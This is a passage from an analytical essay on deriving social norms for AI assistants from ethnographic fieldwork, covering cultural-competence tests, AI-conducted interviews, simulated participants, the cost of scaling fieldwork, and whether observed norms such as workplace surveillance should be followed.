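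These qualities are not yet norms. "Geographical breadth" names something the tutor should consider, but the students defined it partly as a question about how much local or global context to give. One participant found it hard to separate noticing an issue from taking a position on it, because having a position is what makes people notice the issue. Soni and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were also the wrong people for this tutor, which was meant for high school students in India, and suggest that future studies recruit teachers and students. Only six of the MIT students and 12 of the Indian professionals came to the final discussions, and the Indian group lost some of its time to technical problems.

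CALMA comes closer than STELA to observing use, but its participants used the tutor because researchers paid them to, so they would ask it different questions than a teenager with an essay due the next morning.

### Testing for meaning as well as facts

Qualitative evidence can also help developers test a model. Many tests of cultural knowledge use questions with a fixed answer. Orlowski and colleagues give examples such as where in Singapore the Merlion is, or whether Singaporeans value being on time. A model can answer these correctly and still offend someone in Singapore, just as a tourist who has memorised a guidebook can.

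Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali shows what such questions leave out. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) recounts that two owners bet equal amounts even when one bird is clearly outmatched, and that a man may stake much of his yearly income this way. The betting is about loyalty and saving face more than money. An AI adviser that knew every fact about cockfighting might correctly tell the man that the odds made his bet a terrible one, but the advice would be useless to him.

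Orlowski and colleagues argue that a model needs to pick up the user's cues, have some grasp of the particular setting, and produce answers with more than surface meaning. They focus on a particular setting because, they argue, no system can represent a whole culture. They don't test these claims or explain how a developer would use the ethnographic studies they call for to decide which of two models is better.

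For *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Diaz and colleagues (2025) held workshops in South Asia to study how people interpreted AI-generated images of their own cultures. They concluded that simple scores can't measure cultural representation on their own, because it depends on how people read an image. They want developers to combine these scores with interpretation and to consider more carefully whose expertise counts.

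A workshop takes time, and a developer may want to test every new version of a model. Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*, try to automate the idea. They gave ten language models 1,000 items from each of four collections of norms. The models responded to each item twice, once by choosing from a fixed set of answers and once by also giving a short explanation. Another model, GPT-5, then graded the explanations from 0 to 1, using a different standard for each collection.

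| What the explanation had to do | Norms came from | Scores of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Include every essential part of the norm | Stories set in 75 countries | 0.40 to 0.55 |
| Give the norm of a subgroup, not just the country | Statements about groups in 145 countries | 0.39 to 0.58 |
| Explain what a symbol means | Queries about symbols in 17 countries | 0.54 to 0.79 |
| Connect the person, the situation and the norm | Accounts from more than 120 cultural groups | 0.30 to 0.81 |

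Vo and Koyejo conclude that short answers make models look more culturally competent than they are. The low scores for explanations support this, but their other results are mixed. The models' judgements were usually more accurate without explanations when every item counted equally, but more accurate with them, averaging 0.74 against 0.67, when rare answers counted as much as common ones. That improvement may just come from the little extra reasoning that explaining prompts. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

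Asking people to explain a norm is an unreliable test of whether they understand it, because many people follow norms they can't explain. Nurse B, whose whole explanation was "Not at the trolley", would fail. The opposite failure matters more for AI. A model could write an excellent paragraph about interruptions and drug errors, then announce a phone call in the middle of a count because the request didn't mention norms.

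The grading also has limits. Three trained people checked 400 of the graded answers, and their ratings generally tracked GPT-5's closely. But there were 78 large disagreements, and about 30 of these involved fine distinctions between subgroups, where a developer would most want help from fieldwork. Three people also can't belong to all of the cultures in the test. They could check whether an explanation matched the written norm, but they would have had no way of knowing whether the norm was right. A language model had also helped produce many of the written norms. For the subgroup collection, it turned single statements into characters and situations, which people then reviewed.

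A developer with a norm statement from the ward could build a better test with fairly little effort. The developer would describe a situation to the model without mentioning the norm, then observe what the model does.

| Situation | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| A patient's daughter phones while the nurse is counting tablets | Take a message |
| The daughter phones while the nurse is wheeling the trolley to the next bed | Pass on the call |
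| The daughter phones while the nurse is measuring a dose into a syringe | Take a message |
| A doctor has a routine question while the nurse is counting | Hold the question |
| A patient collapses while the nurse is counting | Interrupt at once |

A model that never interrupted would get three of these five right. The developer should therefore score the cases in pairs, such as the two calls that differ only in what the nurse is doing, and give credit only if the model gets both right. The descriptions should also include plenty of irrelevant detail, as a real ward would. The best test items would be incidents from the field notes that the ethnographer didn't use to write the norm, and nurses could decide the correct answers.

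### What models learn from principles

A developer can train a model on a norm instead of putting it in the instructions. This is only worthwhile if the training changes how the model behaves in cases it hasn't seen. Researchers at Anthropic have evidence on this, though it concerns ethics in general, not norms from fieldwork.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas. This is striking because the model faced the dilemmas itself in the test, whereas in training it only advised people who faced them. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behaved well also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

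Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since some kinds of training carry over to new situations but developers can't yet count on this happening.

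If the results of Kutasov and colleagues apply to the ward, training an assistant on a thousand examples of correctly holding back a phone call might work poorly. The model could learn to hold back phone calls but still interrupt with a text message. Material that explains why nurses guard the count from interruption, and shows people weighing this against other needs, might work better. Ethnographers already produce such material in their thick descriptions, and a developer who reduces these to a rule discards most of it.

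Explaining the reasons for a norm helps less when the norm is arbitrary. A model that understands why a miscount is dangerous can work out that the syringe matters too, but it can't work out from reasons whether the car on the right or the left has priority at an American four-way stop. It has to learn such norms as facts, and examples are a good way to teach them.

Training can also make a model apply a norm too widely. Askell and colleagues worry that if they taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, it might come to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about helping. A model trained on the ward's rule could similarly learn that staff need protecting from patients' families, and become unhelpful to relatives everywhere. If a norm holds on only one ward, it helps if the model learns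 it only for that context, provided the model can tell when it is on that ward. Putting such a norm in the hospital's instructions is usually safer, and someone can delete it from there when the hospital buys a tablet-counting machine.

### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have taken norms from fieldwork, trained a model on them, and measured the model's behavior in the place the norms came from. Bergman and colleagues leave open whether rules from communities reduce harm more than developers' rules do. Soni and colleagues suggest comparing a model trained on their participants' preferences with one trained on ordinary data, but they haven't done it. Yang and colleagues' study of a crossing game comes closest in design, but it involved no fieldwork.

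Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design. A hospital could try three versions of a message-passing assistant on the ward, one with no local instructions, one with rules from an hour's interview with the nurses, and one with norm statements from two months of fieldwork. The important comparison is between the last two. Almost any local information would probably be better than none, and fieldwork costs far more than an interview, so it is worth the money only if it reveals something the interview missed.

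Researchers would also have to choose carefully what to measure. Staff objections are good evidence of a norm, but an assistant trained to avoid them could do very well by never passing on a call, and the nurses might not find out until a patient's daughter asked why nobody had rung her back. Schmer-Galunder warns against optimising for a simple measure of something complicated, and compares it to the scientific forestry of eighteenth-century Germany. Foresters planted timber trees in neat rows and got more timber, but they also removed the undergrowth and the animals that lived in it. The soil deteriorated, and generations later the forests began to die.

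## How far fieldwork can be scaled

Two months of fieldwork on one ward is manageable for a trial. But a company might sell the same assistant to a thousand wards, and one ethnographer would need about 167 years to spend two months on each.

The company could finish in a year by hiring 167 ethnographers, so researcher time is mostly a question of money. The number of settings is a separate limit, because what an ethnographer learns on one ward may not hold on the next. Some norms apply so rarely that she may leave before they come up, and people may change a norm after she has gone. Methods that ease one of these limits can make another worse.

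### Waiting for something rare

Suppose a ward has a norm about how staff talk to each other near a family whose relative has just died, and it comes into play on 2% of days. If those days fall independently of each other, the chance that an ethnographer sees at least one of them in *n* days is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

This gives 45% for 30 days and 95% for 150 days. The number of days needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the daily probability, so she would need about three years to be fairly sure of seeing something that happens once a year.

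Seeing it once may not be enough, because she also has to work out what the reaction meant. If she relies on watching alone, her chance of seeing it at least twice is only 12% in 30 days and 80% in 150. Prohibitions take even longer to learn this way. If staff break this norm one time in ten, she would need about 1,500 days for a 95% chance of seeing a breach. In practice she would ask the nurses about the last death on the ward, or one of them would warn her before she walked into the room.

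Rare days also tend to cluster. A norm that matters only in the week of Christmas applies on about 2% of days too, but a 30-day stay that starts on a random date has only a 10% chance of overlapping with that week, and a 150-day stay has a 43% chance. An ethnographer who came one day a week for a year would be there that week and would spend only 52 days on the ward, but the nurses might keep treating her as a visitor.

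### More wards or more months

The ethnographer could spend all 150 days on one ward or divide them among five. The first two rows of this table cover the case where all five wards have the norm about bereaved families.

| Chance of | One ward for 150 days | Five wards for 30 days each |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the norm come into play at least once | 95% | 95% |
| Seeing it at least twice on the same ward | 80% | 47% |
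| Seeing it at all, if only one of the five wards has it | 19% | 45% |

A longer stay lets her see how the same people behave on other occasions, which helps her tell a norm from one nurse's bad mood. Visiting more wards reduces the risk that she sees only an unusual one. The table slightly overstates her chances under the five-ward plan, because she has to learn the job five times. If that takes ten days on each ward, her chance of recognising the norm at least once falls to 87%, compared with 94% on a single ward.

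One ward can be enough to show that a norm exists, if the staff there correct each other for breaking it and apologise when they break it themselves. But an ethnographer can learn almost nothing from one ward about how common the norm is. If she finds it on three of five randomly chosen wards, the true share of wards with the norm could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. She would need nearly 400 wards to estimate that share to within five percentage points. A survey could produce the same estimate much more cheaply, once fieldwork has shown what to ask.

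Researchers often stop collecting data when new interviews or observations no longer add anything new, a point they call saturation. This works well for common expectations. But if only one nurse in ten would mention an expectation, a researcher who interviews twelve nurses has a 28% chance of never hearing about it. Twelve nurses from the day shift might also agree completely but know little about what people expect on the night shift.

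### Ways to stretch fieldwork

Rapid ethnography compresses fieldwork into days or weeks, usually by narrowing the question beforehand. It suits the study of events that happen constantly. The researchers who filmed robots in English towns and at an airport learned a lot from a few hours of video because the robots kept encountering people. An ethnographer who spent a week on the ward would see plenty of drug rounds but would have only a 13% chance of seeing how staff behave around a bereaved family. She would also leave before the nurses trusted her enough to let her see their shortcuts.

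Teams can cover many more places than a single fieldworker. In the late 1990s the World Bank sent local researchers into poor communities in 23 countries for *Voices of the Poor*. The blogger benn writes in *Compacting* that almost 400 people worked on the project and produced close to 10,000 pages of field notes and national reports. It took two years, and team members worked 14 to 15 hours a day on average. The researchers in Uzbekistan wrote that their most important finding was a feeling of insight and sympathy for their own people. Someone combining reports from 23 countries can read that sentence without gaining the insight. A team also has no single person who remembers all the incidents and can compare them.

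Reusing old ethnographies is cheaper than either. Dourish took his example of justified anger on Ifaluk from a study by an anthropologist with no interest in technology, and a language model could search thousands of such studies for passages about interruption. But nobody can ask the people in them follow-up questions, and the ethnographer may not have recorded what a developer needs. The norms may also have changed decades ago. People who let an anthropologist into their homes also didn't agree to help train a commercial product.

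A company can also send an ethnographer to homes where people have reported breakdowns when using its product, so she doesn't have to wait for one to happen. The drawback is that the assistant has to offend somebody first, and, as with smart-home devices, complaints will seldom come from guests or children.

Breakdown reports also keep arriving after the study ends. Suppose a tenth of the norms on a ward change each year. After five years, only about 59% of the ethnographer's norm statements would still be right, and the developer wouldn't know which ones. A sudden run of complaints would suggest where to look. Return visits cost less than the original study because the ethnographer already knows where to stand and what to watch for.

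### 80,508 interviews in a week

Of the methods used in fieldwork, AI companies have scaled up interviews the most. Anthropic (2025) introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that interviews people by text, and tested it on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs, recruited through crowdworking platforms. Claude used the researchers' goals and hypotheses to draft a plan with questions, which the researchers edited. It then interviewed each person for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its follow-up questions to the answers. A researcher analysed the transcripts with Claude's help, and a separate AI tool grouped them by theme.

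Some of the answers described norms. A salesperson had heard colleagues say that they could recognise AI-written emails and thought slightly less of the senders, whom they considered too lazy to write personally. A short chat was enough to find both this normative expectation and the penalty for breaking it. In the general sample, 69% of people mentioned a social stigma around using AI at work. One fact-checker had kept quiet when a colleague said they hated AI.

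The interviews were less useful for knowledge that people can't put into words. A microbiologist described working with bacteria that had to reach particular colours before the next step, and said the differences "have to be seen to be understood". The interviewer learned that this knowledge existed but not what the colours looked like.

In the same month, Anthropic invited users of Claude.ai to be interviewed about their hopes and fears for AI. Its study, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, covers 80,508 people in 159 countries who answered in 70 languages within a week. One person would need seven to ten years of full-time work to do that many interviews at 10 to 15 minutes each. Quoting the study's appendix, benn says that Anthropic interviewed 112,846 people and discarded about 32,000 of the interviews as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal".

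Interviewing more people doesn't correct for who chose to take part. Anthropic acknowledges that these were active users who had already found Claude worth using, and that asking about hopes before fears may have made the answers more positive. A separate survey of 51,993 Americans, weighted to match the population, suggests how much the choice of participants could matter (Anthropic, 2026). In that survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about AI and job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. A larger study of users would still mostly miss the second group.

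Claude also did most of the coding. It sorted each interview by the person's main hope, their concerns, and features such as occupation. It also picked out representative quotes, which staff then reviewed for identifying details. According to benn, the appendix says that Anthropic validated these classifiers by hand and based its categories on clusters in the answers. This seems a reasonable way to count common themes, such as the worry about unreliable AI that 27% of people raised. It is riskier for rare ones, because an expectation that 30 people in one country mention could easily disappear into a broader category. A misunderstanding could also go uncorrected, since Claude both asked the questions and interpreted the answers.

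The study wasn't designed to find norms. One of its main questions was what AI would do for people if they could wave a magic wand, and the answers to that describe wishes rather than what other people expect. A developer looking for norms might instead ask users when an AI last embarrassed them in front of somebody. A user who was asked on the same evening she turned off spoken messages might still remember who was in the room.

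Publishing so many interviews also risks identifying participants. Anthropic released the transcripts from its 1,250-person test with the participants' consent. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available AI models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works. A norm statement needs detailed evidence about a setting, and those details can identify the people in it.

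### Whether people do what they tell the interviewer

Anthropic has records of how people use Claude, so it could check what people say against what they do. In the 1,250-person test, 65% of participants said AI mainly helped them with tasks at work, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's records, 47% of Claude use was helping people with tasks, 49% was doing tasks for them, and the rest was unclassified.

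This might mean that people overstate their own part in the work, but the comparison can't establish that. The records covered people other than the participants, and counted tasks instead of people. Participants may also have used other companies' models or reworked Claude's answers after the chat ended, and the records wouldn't show either.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) compares the larger set of interviews with Claude use by occupation. More people felt that AI threatened their jobs in occupations where Claude was used for a larger share of the tasks, with an increase of 1.3 percentage points for every extra ten percentage points of tasks. Their worries roughly match the pattern of use, but the comparison doesn't test whether people described their own behaviour accurately. Claude also inferred the occupations from the interviews, and may have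 got some wrong.

Neither study matches a person's answers with that person's own use. Anthropic's terms for interviews since 23 March 2026 allow it to combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, and to compare their answers across studies to see how their views change. This could help with both problems, but only for what happens inside the chat. The records can't show whether the salesperson's colleagues actually treat people differently for sending AI-written emails.

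### AI and human interviewers compared

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned university students to a human or an AI interviewer, who asked about times they had needed help with their studies. All the interviews used the same typed chat, and the two human interviewers had some training but weren't experts. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text per interview. One of the researchers and a student assistant each scored how specific a sample of the answers was, and their scores showed no clear difference between the AI and human interviews. But with only 41 interviews, the study couldn't rule out a gap of up to three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

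On the first day, the AI repeated questions and once produced long irrelevant passages, so the researchers threw out its four interviews and revised the system. Participants skipped 22 questions, all asked by the AI. The AI was a very small model that ran on the researchers' own computer, and current models are far more capable. But a chat window removes much of a human interviewer's advantage, because she can't see the person hesitate.

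Expert interviewers still seem to do better than AI. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, cite earlier research in which AI performed about as well as student interviewers but collected less rich material than experts. For their own study of 571 people in Germany, they tried replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5, but it interviewed worse. It lost focus and asked too many follow-up questions, probably because they had written their instructions for GPT-4o.

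Participants' opinions of AI interviewers vary. Nearly all the professionals in Anthropic's first test were satisfied with the conversation. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 19 of 66 respondents thought the questions were too generic, and the same number said the AI wasn't sensitive enough to their answers. That study advises against relying on AI interviews alone for sensitive topics or when people need to discuss things like diagrams and screenshots.

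Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) raise deeper objections in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*. They argue that Anthropic Interviewer follows fixed instructions instead of having a conversation, and that it can't reflect on how its own assumptions affect what people tell it. They add that it has no position in relation to the people it interviews, because it has no life history. For example, someone who grew up poor may find it easier to discuss debt with an interviewer who did too.

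The point about fixed instructions is the weakest, since human interviewers also follow a guide and Claude writes its follow-up questions in response to each answer. The argument from position is stronger, but it doesn't always favour human interviewers. Anthropic's researchers were surprised by how candidly people talked about grief, money and failed relationships, and thought this might be because being vulnerable with a machine carries little social risk. Nurses might tell an AI about shortcuts they would hide from a person, provided they didn't think the hospital was reading the transcripts.

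A researcher's position matters more when they are trying to learn a norm by taking part. Nurse B led the ethnographer away from the trolley because the ethnographer was working as a clerk, and nurses do that when a clerk makes a mistake. An AI that interviews nurse B after her shift has no job on the ward, so it can't make that mistake.

Researchers disagree about whether to use AI in this kind of work. A 2025 open letter opposed any use of generative AI in qualitative research that depends on researchers reflecting on their own part in it. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) replied in *Beyond Binary Positions* that rejecting the technology entirely would isolate the field, and called for critical use instead. *Uses and Misuses of Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* more usefully distinguishes models that extend a researcher's analysis from models that replace it.

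### Thick description by machine

In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) want to scale up interpretation as well as interviewing. They argue that large organisations rely on numbers because numbers are the only information they can process in bulk. A hospital system can track readmission rates, for example, but not what an illness does to someone's family life. Until recently only people could write or evaluate thick descriptions, so organisations had no practical way to use them for millions of cases. Language models could now do at least part of this work.

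Kommers and colleagues' most specific proposal, which they haven't tested, is for a model to devise and apply a coding scheme for each new situation while professional coders check a sample of the results. This kind of coding would still reduce descriptions to numerical scores, such as 0 for "not present" and 3 for "highly present". They accept that the result could be another narrow standard that is harder to recognise as one. They also warn that a state able to interpret personal data this well could use it to police what people think.

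A more basic difficulty is that a model can only interpret what somebody has recorded. Given the note that nurse A kept counting and didn't look up, a current model could write a convincing explanation based on rank and concentration on hospital wards, even if the real reason was that nurse A was hard of hearing. The ethnographer found out which explanation was right by staying on the ward.

Kommers and colleagues' example of thick description also depends on earlier fieldwork. People in the Trobriand Islands crossed dangerous water in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski showed that these objects symbolized achievement and standing. A model given only a list of the exchanges would probably explain them correctly today, because Malinowski went there and published what he learned.

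Deana Kotiga, a former member of the ethnography team at the research company Ipsos, argues that language models make poor ethnographers. She finds that they turn half-formed ideas into finished ones when an ethnographer still needs to stay uncertain. They also fill silences, whereas she counts to ten before replying because people often say what matters only after a pause. She discloses that she wrote her essay with a language model's help.

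How long an AI interviewer stays silent depends partly on its settings. In an early test by Wuttke and colleagues, some people felt that the voice interviewer interrupted them while they were still thinking. The researchers adjusted its timing, and in the main study most people found the balance reasonable. The early conclusions Kotiga complains about are harder to prevent, because a fluent explanation can stop a researcher from looking further. Asking the model for rival explanations, and for the observation that would distinguish them, would reduce the danger, but someone would still have to go and make that observation.

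### Simulated participants

The cheapest way to scale up fieldwork would be to have a model play the people being studied. *Feeding the Brain and Selling the Soul* (St. Gray, Kochever and Zarei, 2026) reports a nine-month trial of this in research on future cars. Models played customers such as Bea, a teacher, and described the trips those customers would take.

One of Bea's 30 trips was to adopt a dog. The team hadn't thought of that, although some of them had taken a new dog home themselves. But the simulated trips felt flat. When the researchers asked for something new, the models repeated an earlier trip about half the time. They also left out what makes one commute different from another, such as a traffic jam or a worried driver. The team used models from 2024, and newer ones would probably repeat themselves less. St. Gray and colleagues still conclude that researchers shouldn't use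 AI as a substitute for human participants.

Results from simulated surveys are mixed. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reviews research in which models reproduced overall patterns in American political surveys, and later studies in which they misrepresented differences within and between groups. Simulations can be tied more closely to real people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) mentions a project by Park and colleagues that based its simulated participants on two-hour interviews with a thousand people, though those interviews still had to be arranged.

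Researchers can check a simulated survey against real answers to the same questions. This is harder with a qualitative interview, where what the person says is itself the finding. A current model playing a nurse might well say that nobody should interrupt her while she is counting medicines, since interruptions are a well-known cause of drug errors. That would be a good guess to test on a ward, but it wouldn't show whether the nurses there expect this of each other, or whether doctors interrupt anyway and get away with it.

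Simulated participants are more defensible for practicing interviews. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) looks at using them to improve an interview guide before researchers talk to real people. If a question confuses a simulated nurse, the researcher can reword it without taking up a real nurse's time.

### What a model can take over

Models can already do much of the work that comes after someone has made a record. They can also ask many of the questions, as long as someone knows roughly what to ask about.

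| Step of fieldwork | What a model could do | What a person needs to be there for |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to go | Sort breakdown reports and search old studies | Getting people to agree, and noticing who wasn't asked |
| Interviewing | Ask thousands of people about particular incidents | Asking about something that both people have just seen |
| Observing | Transcribe recordings and find similar moments | Deciding what to record, and seeing what the camera misses |
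| Taking part | Very little | Doing a job badly enough for someone to correct her |
| Coding and writing norm statements | Produce a first draft and look for counterexamples | Explaining notes that only make sense to someone who was there |
| Keeping norms up to date | Monitor complaints and interview people again | Finding out why the complaints changed |

Under this division, an ethnographer could spend most of her two months on the ward and leave much of the transcribing and sorting to a model. That might let her cover two or three wards in the time one takes now, but not a thousand. A company with a thousand wards would do better to send her to a few very different ones, use AI interviews to check how widely each norm holds, and send her back where the answers conflict.

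The main objection to the table is that an AI assistant already has a role on the ward, where it makes mistakes and people correct it, as hospital staff did when they shouted at the TUG delivery robot. If the assistant recorded every correction, it could collect more breakdowns in a week than an ethnographer sees in a year. These records may be better evidence than fieldwork for norms about how to treat the assistant itself.

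However, the staff would know that the assistant was recording them, and patients and visitors would have had little say in whether it recorded them too. It would also hear only what people were willing to say in front of it. The nurse who let a doctor interrupt her count complained about him only after he had left, and she might not have complained at all in front of a machine that belonged to the hospital.

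## Which observed norms an AI system should follow

An assistant that recorded every correction on the ward could learn very accurately what the nurses expect of each other, but that wouldn't determine whether it should follow those expectations. The nurses expect clerks to keep quiet during a drug count, which protects patients, but they might also expect new staff to keep quiet about a senior nurse's mistakes, which doesn't protect patients. An ethnographer would find both norms the same way, from reprimands and apologies.

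### The missing premise

The argument for building an observed norm into an AI system goes roughly like this:

1. People here expect each other to do X.
2. The AI system acts here.
3. Therefore, the system should do X.

Observing that people follow a norm doesn't show that an AI system should follow it, because the observation only describes how things are. Even Bicchieri's normative expectations are facts about what people believe. The simplest way to complete the argument is to add the premise that anyone who acts here should do what people here expect. That is bad advice when the norm is unjust, but otherwise it is pretty good advice for a new clerk, because people plan around each other's expectations and a newcomer often doesn't know what trouble a norm prevents.

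In *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026) studied smart homes in Jordan, where many employers watch their domestic workers on camera. They interviewed 30 people in 2022 and 28 in 2025, including employers, workers, officials and activists. Most domestic workers in Jordan are migrants, and they can't resign, change employers or leave the country without their employer's written approval. Some workers had questioned the cameras in 2022, but by 2025 they mostly adapted to them, and one explained, "I cannot say anything."

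An observer in one of these homes might see a norm that everyone follows and nobody disputes. But an activist told the researchers that what looks like acceptance "is often survival". This supports Gerard and Volkova's warning against reading acceptance as endorsement. An assistant that did what people expected would help the employer keep watch.

Other norms are contested, so an AI system has no single expectation to follow. For *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK. Some of their employers had asked them to check what the children, mostly aged 6 to 12, were saying to an AI speaker. One worker felt this intruded on both the child's privacy and her own. The parents' expectation is not clearly unjust, because a parent has a much better claim to know what a seven-year-old is asking than an employer has to watch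 an adult all day.

Other norms let people bend a rule, such as piggybacking ahead of a blocked driver at a four-way stop. For these norms, the question is whether a self-driving car has the same permission as a human driver. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, borrow the useful idea of presumed consent from tort law. It covers someone who acts without asking because they reasonably believe the other person would agree, like a stranger who taps you on the shoulder to ask for directions. The act usually has to be minor and customary.

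A human driver seems to have permission to piggyback, since the blocked driver loses nothing. But that driver might not agree to a company programming thousands of cars to take every such gap. If not, the cars wouldn't have permission, even if the ethnographer had described the norm perfectly.

A better premise is that an AI system should do what people in that setting would expect of something in its position, unless it has a strong enough reason not to. This leaves open who decides which reasons are strong enough, and how a machine's position differs from a person's.

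### A presumption in favour of established norms

The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum has an answer for norms about personal information. Her theory of contextual integrity treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy. You can tell a friend about your troubled marriage without losing any privacy, but you'd be angry if the friend told others.

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each information flow by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the conditions on passing it along (the "transmission principle"). Comparing these features before and after a new technology is introduced shows how it changes the flow, for example when parents who used to look in on their nanny install an AI camera that detects crying.

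| Feature | A parent looks into the nursery | An AI camera watches the nursery |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The nanny and the baby | The nanny and the baby |
| Sender | The nanny, by being in view | The camera and its maker's software |
| Recipient | The parent at the door | Either parent, anywhere, and perhaps the maker |
| Type of information | What she is doing at that moment | How quickly she responds to crying, over months |
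| Transmission principle | She can see who is watching her | She can't see who is watching, or when |

The argument that the parents could always see the nanny anyway accounts for only one of the five rows. Nissenbaum makes the same point about video cameras in public places, which stop people from seeing who is watching them.

If the new flow breaks an established norm, the theory's default is to keep the norm. That default can be overturned, depending on how the old and new practices compare in three respects: the interests of everyone affected, ethical and political values such as autonomy and fairness, and the purposes of the setting. Nissenbaum illustrates the third with medical confidentiality, which protects patients' interests but also serves the purpose of medicine, because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away. The same test can count against a patient's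 wishes when doctors need to report an infectious disease.

In the nursery, the purpose is to look after the baby. Workers in both Jordan and the UK said they had started to act for the camera, and a nanny who does that may be paying less attention to the child. But several of the workers whom He and colleagues interviewed said cameras could improve care or provide proof in a dispute. On this analysis, an alert that the baby is crying might be acceptable, while a log of the nanny's response times probably wouldn't be. That distinction is more useful to a developer than a general verdict on cameras. The same tests could apply to norms unrelated to information, although Nissenbaum didn't design them for that.

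The most serious objection is that the presumption protects norms that powerful people made. *The Politics of Privacy Theories* (McDonald and Forte, 2020) argues that the most privileged members of a group often set its norms, so an analysis based on norms can miss the people whom a privacy violation would hurt most. It proposes starting from people's vulnerabilities instead. Nissenbaum concedes that it may be naive to see established norms as a fair settlement, and hopes that her three tests will expose "the tyranny of convention".

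In Jordan, any case against the monitoring would have to rest entirely on the tests, because the presumption now favours the employer. It might not have favoured the employer a few years earlier, when households had fewer devices and some workers still objected. A company that introduces monitoring gradually can therefore benefit from a presumption that would have counted against it at the start.

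The tests also have no assigned weights. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* argues that if courts adopted the theory, its complexity would favour companies that profit from data. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, adds that it can't assess technologies that severely disrupt established practices. Nissenbaum has partly answered this by saying that the analysis doesn't need an older practice for comparison. But without an older practice, there is no presumption in its favour, and the evaluator has only a list of values to balance.

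### Letting people decide, and limiting what they can decide

Another approach is to have the people a norm affects discuss it and decide. This suits contested norms especially well. The parents, the nanny and the child might agree that the speaker will tell the parents if the child asks about something dangerous and keep everything else private. They might also agree that the child will know about this arrangement. An ethnographer couldn't have observed that norm, because it didn't exist until the family and the nanny agreed on it. People who helped make a rule also have more reason to accept it when it goes against them.

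People still have to live with each other after the discussion, and a nanny who depends on her employer for a visa can't argue with him as an equal. Some workers in the British study felt unable to refuse placements with intrusive cameras because they feared losing their job or visa, or that their agency would blacklist them. McDonald and Forte's criticism therefore applies to deliberation too. A facilitator could meet workers separately, as the researchers in Vietnam did with men and women, and report their views without names, but that wouldn't help much in a home with only one worker. An employer who buys the device and controls its settings can also ignore what everyone agreed.

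A third possibility is to follow local norms only within universal limits. Benthall and Haynes, in *Contexts are Political*, note that recent data protection laws seem to rest on universal rights, which they see as a challenge to contextual integrity. Rights can protect a worker who has no say in the household's norms. They are also practical for a company that sells to millions of homes and can't study each one.

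Jordan shows what can go wrong if the law is the only limit. The country's 2023 data protection law didn't make clear how it applied inside homes. In 2022 employers had mostly justified their cameras on grounds of safety and trust, but by 2025 some were citing the law or what it left out. One employer treated the lack of an explicit ban as permission, saying, "The law does not say we cannot use cameras." Albayaydh and colleagues call this the compliance paradox, because a law meant to protect privacy gave people a new way to defend surveillance. Only seven employers took part in 2025, three of them new to the study, so some of the shift may come from the change in participants.

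Part of the problem may be that Jordan's law was vague and poorly enforced (a labour expert said that "no one checks"), and Albayaydh and colleagues recommend a law that covers household surveillance explicitly. But the law also contributes to the problem directly, because the sponsorship system stops workers from leaving. A developer who wants to protect these workers has to appeal to rights that local law doesn't fully recognise, which leaves a foreign company deciding which rights those are. This seems to me the strongest objection to universal limits, and a good reason to keep the list short.

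These approaches suit different cases, so a developer can combine them. A short list of rights would rule out some norms everywhere. Within those limits, the system would follow established norms unless it had a good reason not to under Nissenbaum's tests, and the people affected would settle contested norms, with some protection for the least powerful.

An AI system needs to know about a norm even when it shouldn't follow it. A home assistant that switched off the employer's cameras might get the worker dismissed. It would do better to refuse to score her work, provided this left her no worse off. To judge whether refusing would harm her, it has to understand what her employer expects and how he is likely to react. Fieldwork on unjust norms is therefore useful, even though nobody should build a system to enforce them.

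### Norms for people and norms for machines

Norms between people also depend on the relationship. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, imagine a chatbot that responds to a lonely, depressed user by asking to change the subject. That might be reasonable for a maths tutor, but it would be a serious failure in a wellness app that screens people's mental health. They argue that developers should work out which norms of a human role carry over to an AI in that role, given how the two differ. An AI doesn't get tired, for example, and probably has no conscious experience. The company that runs it is also a third party to the relationship.

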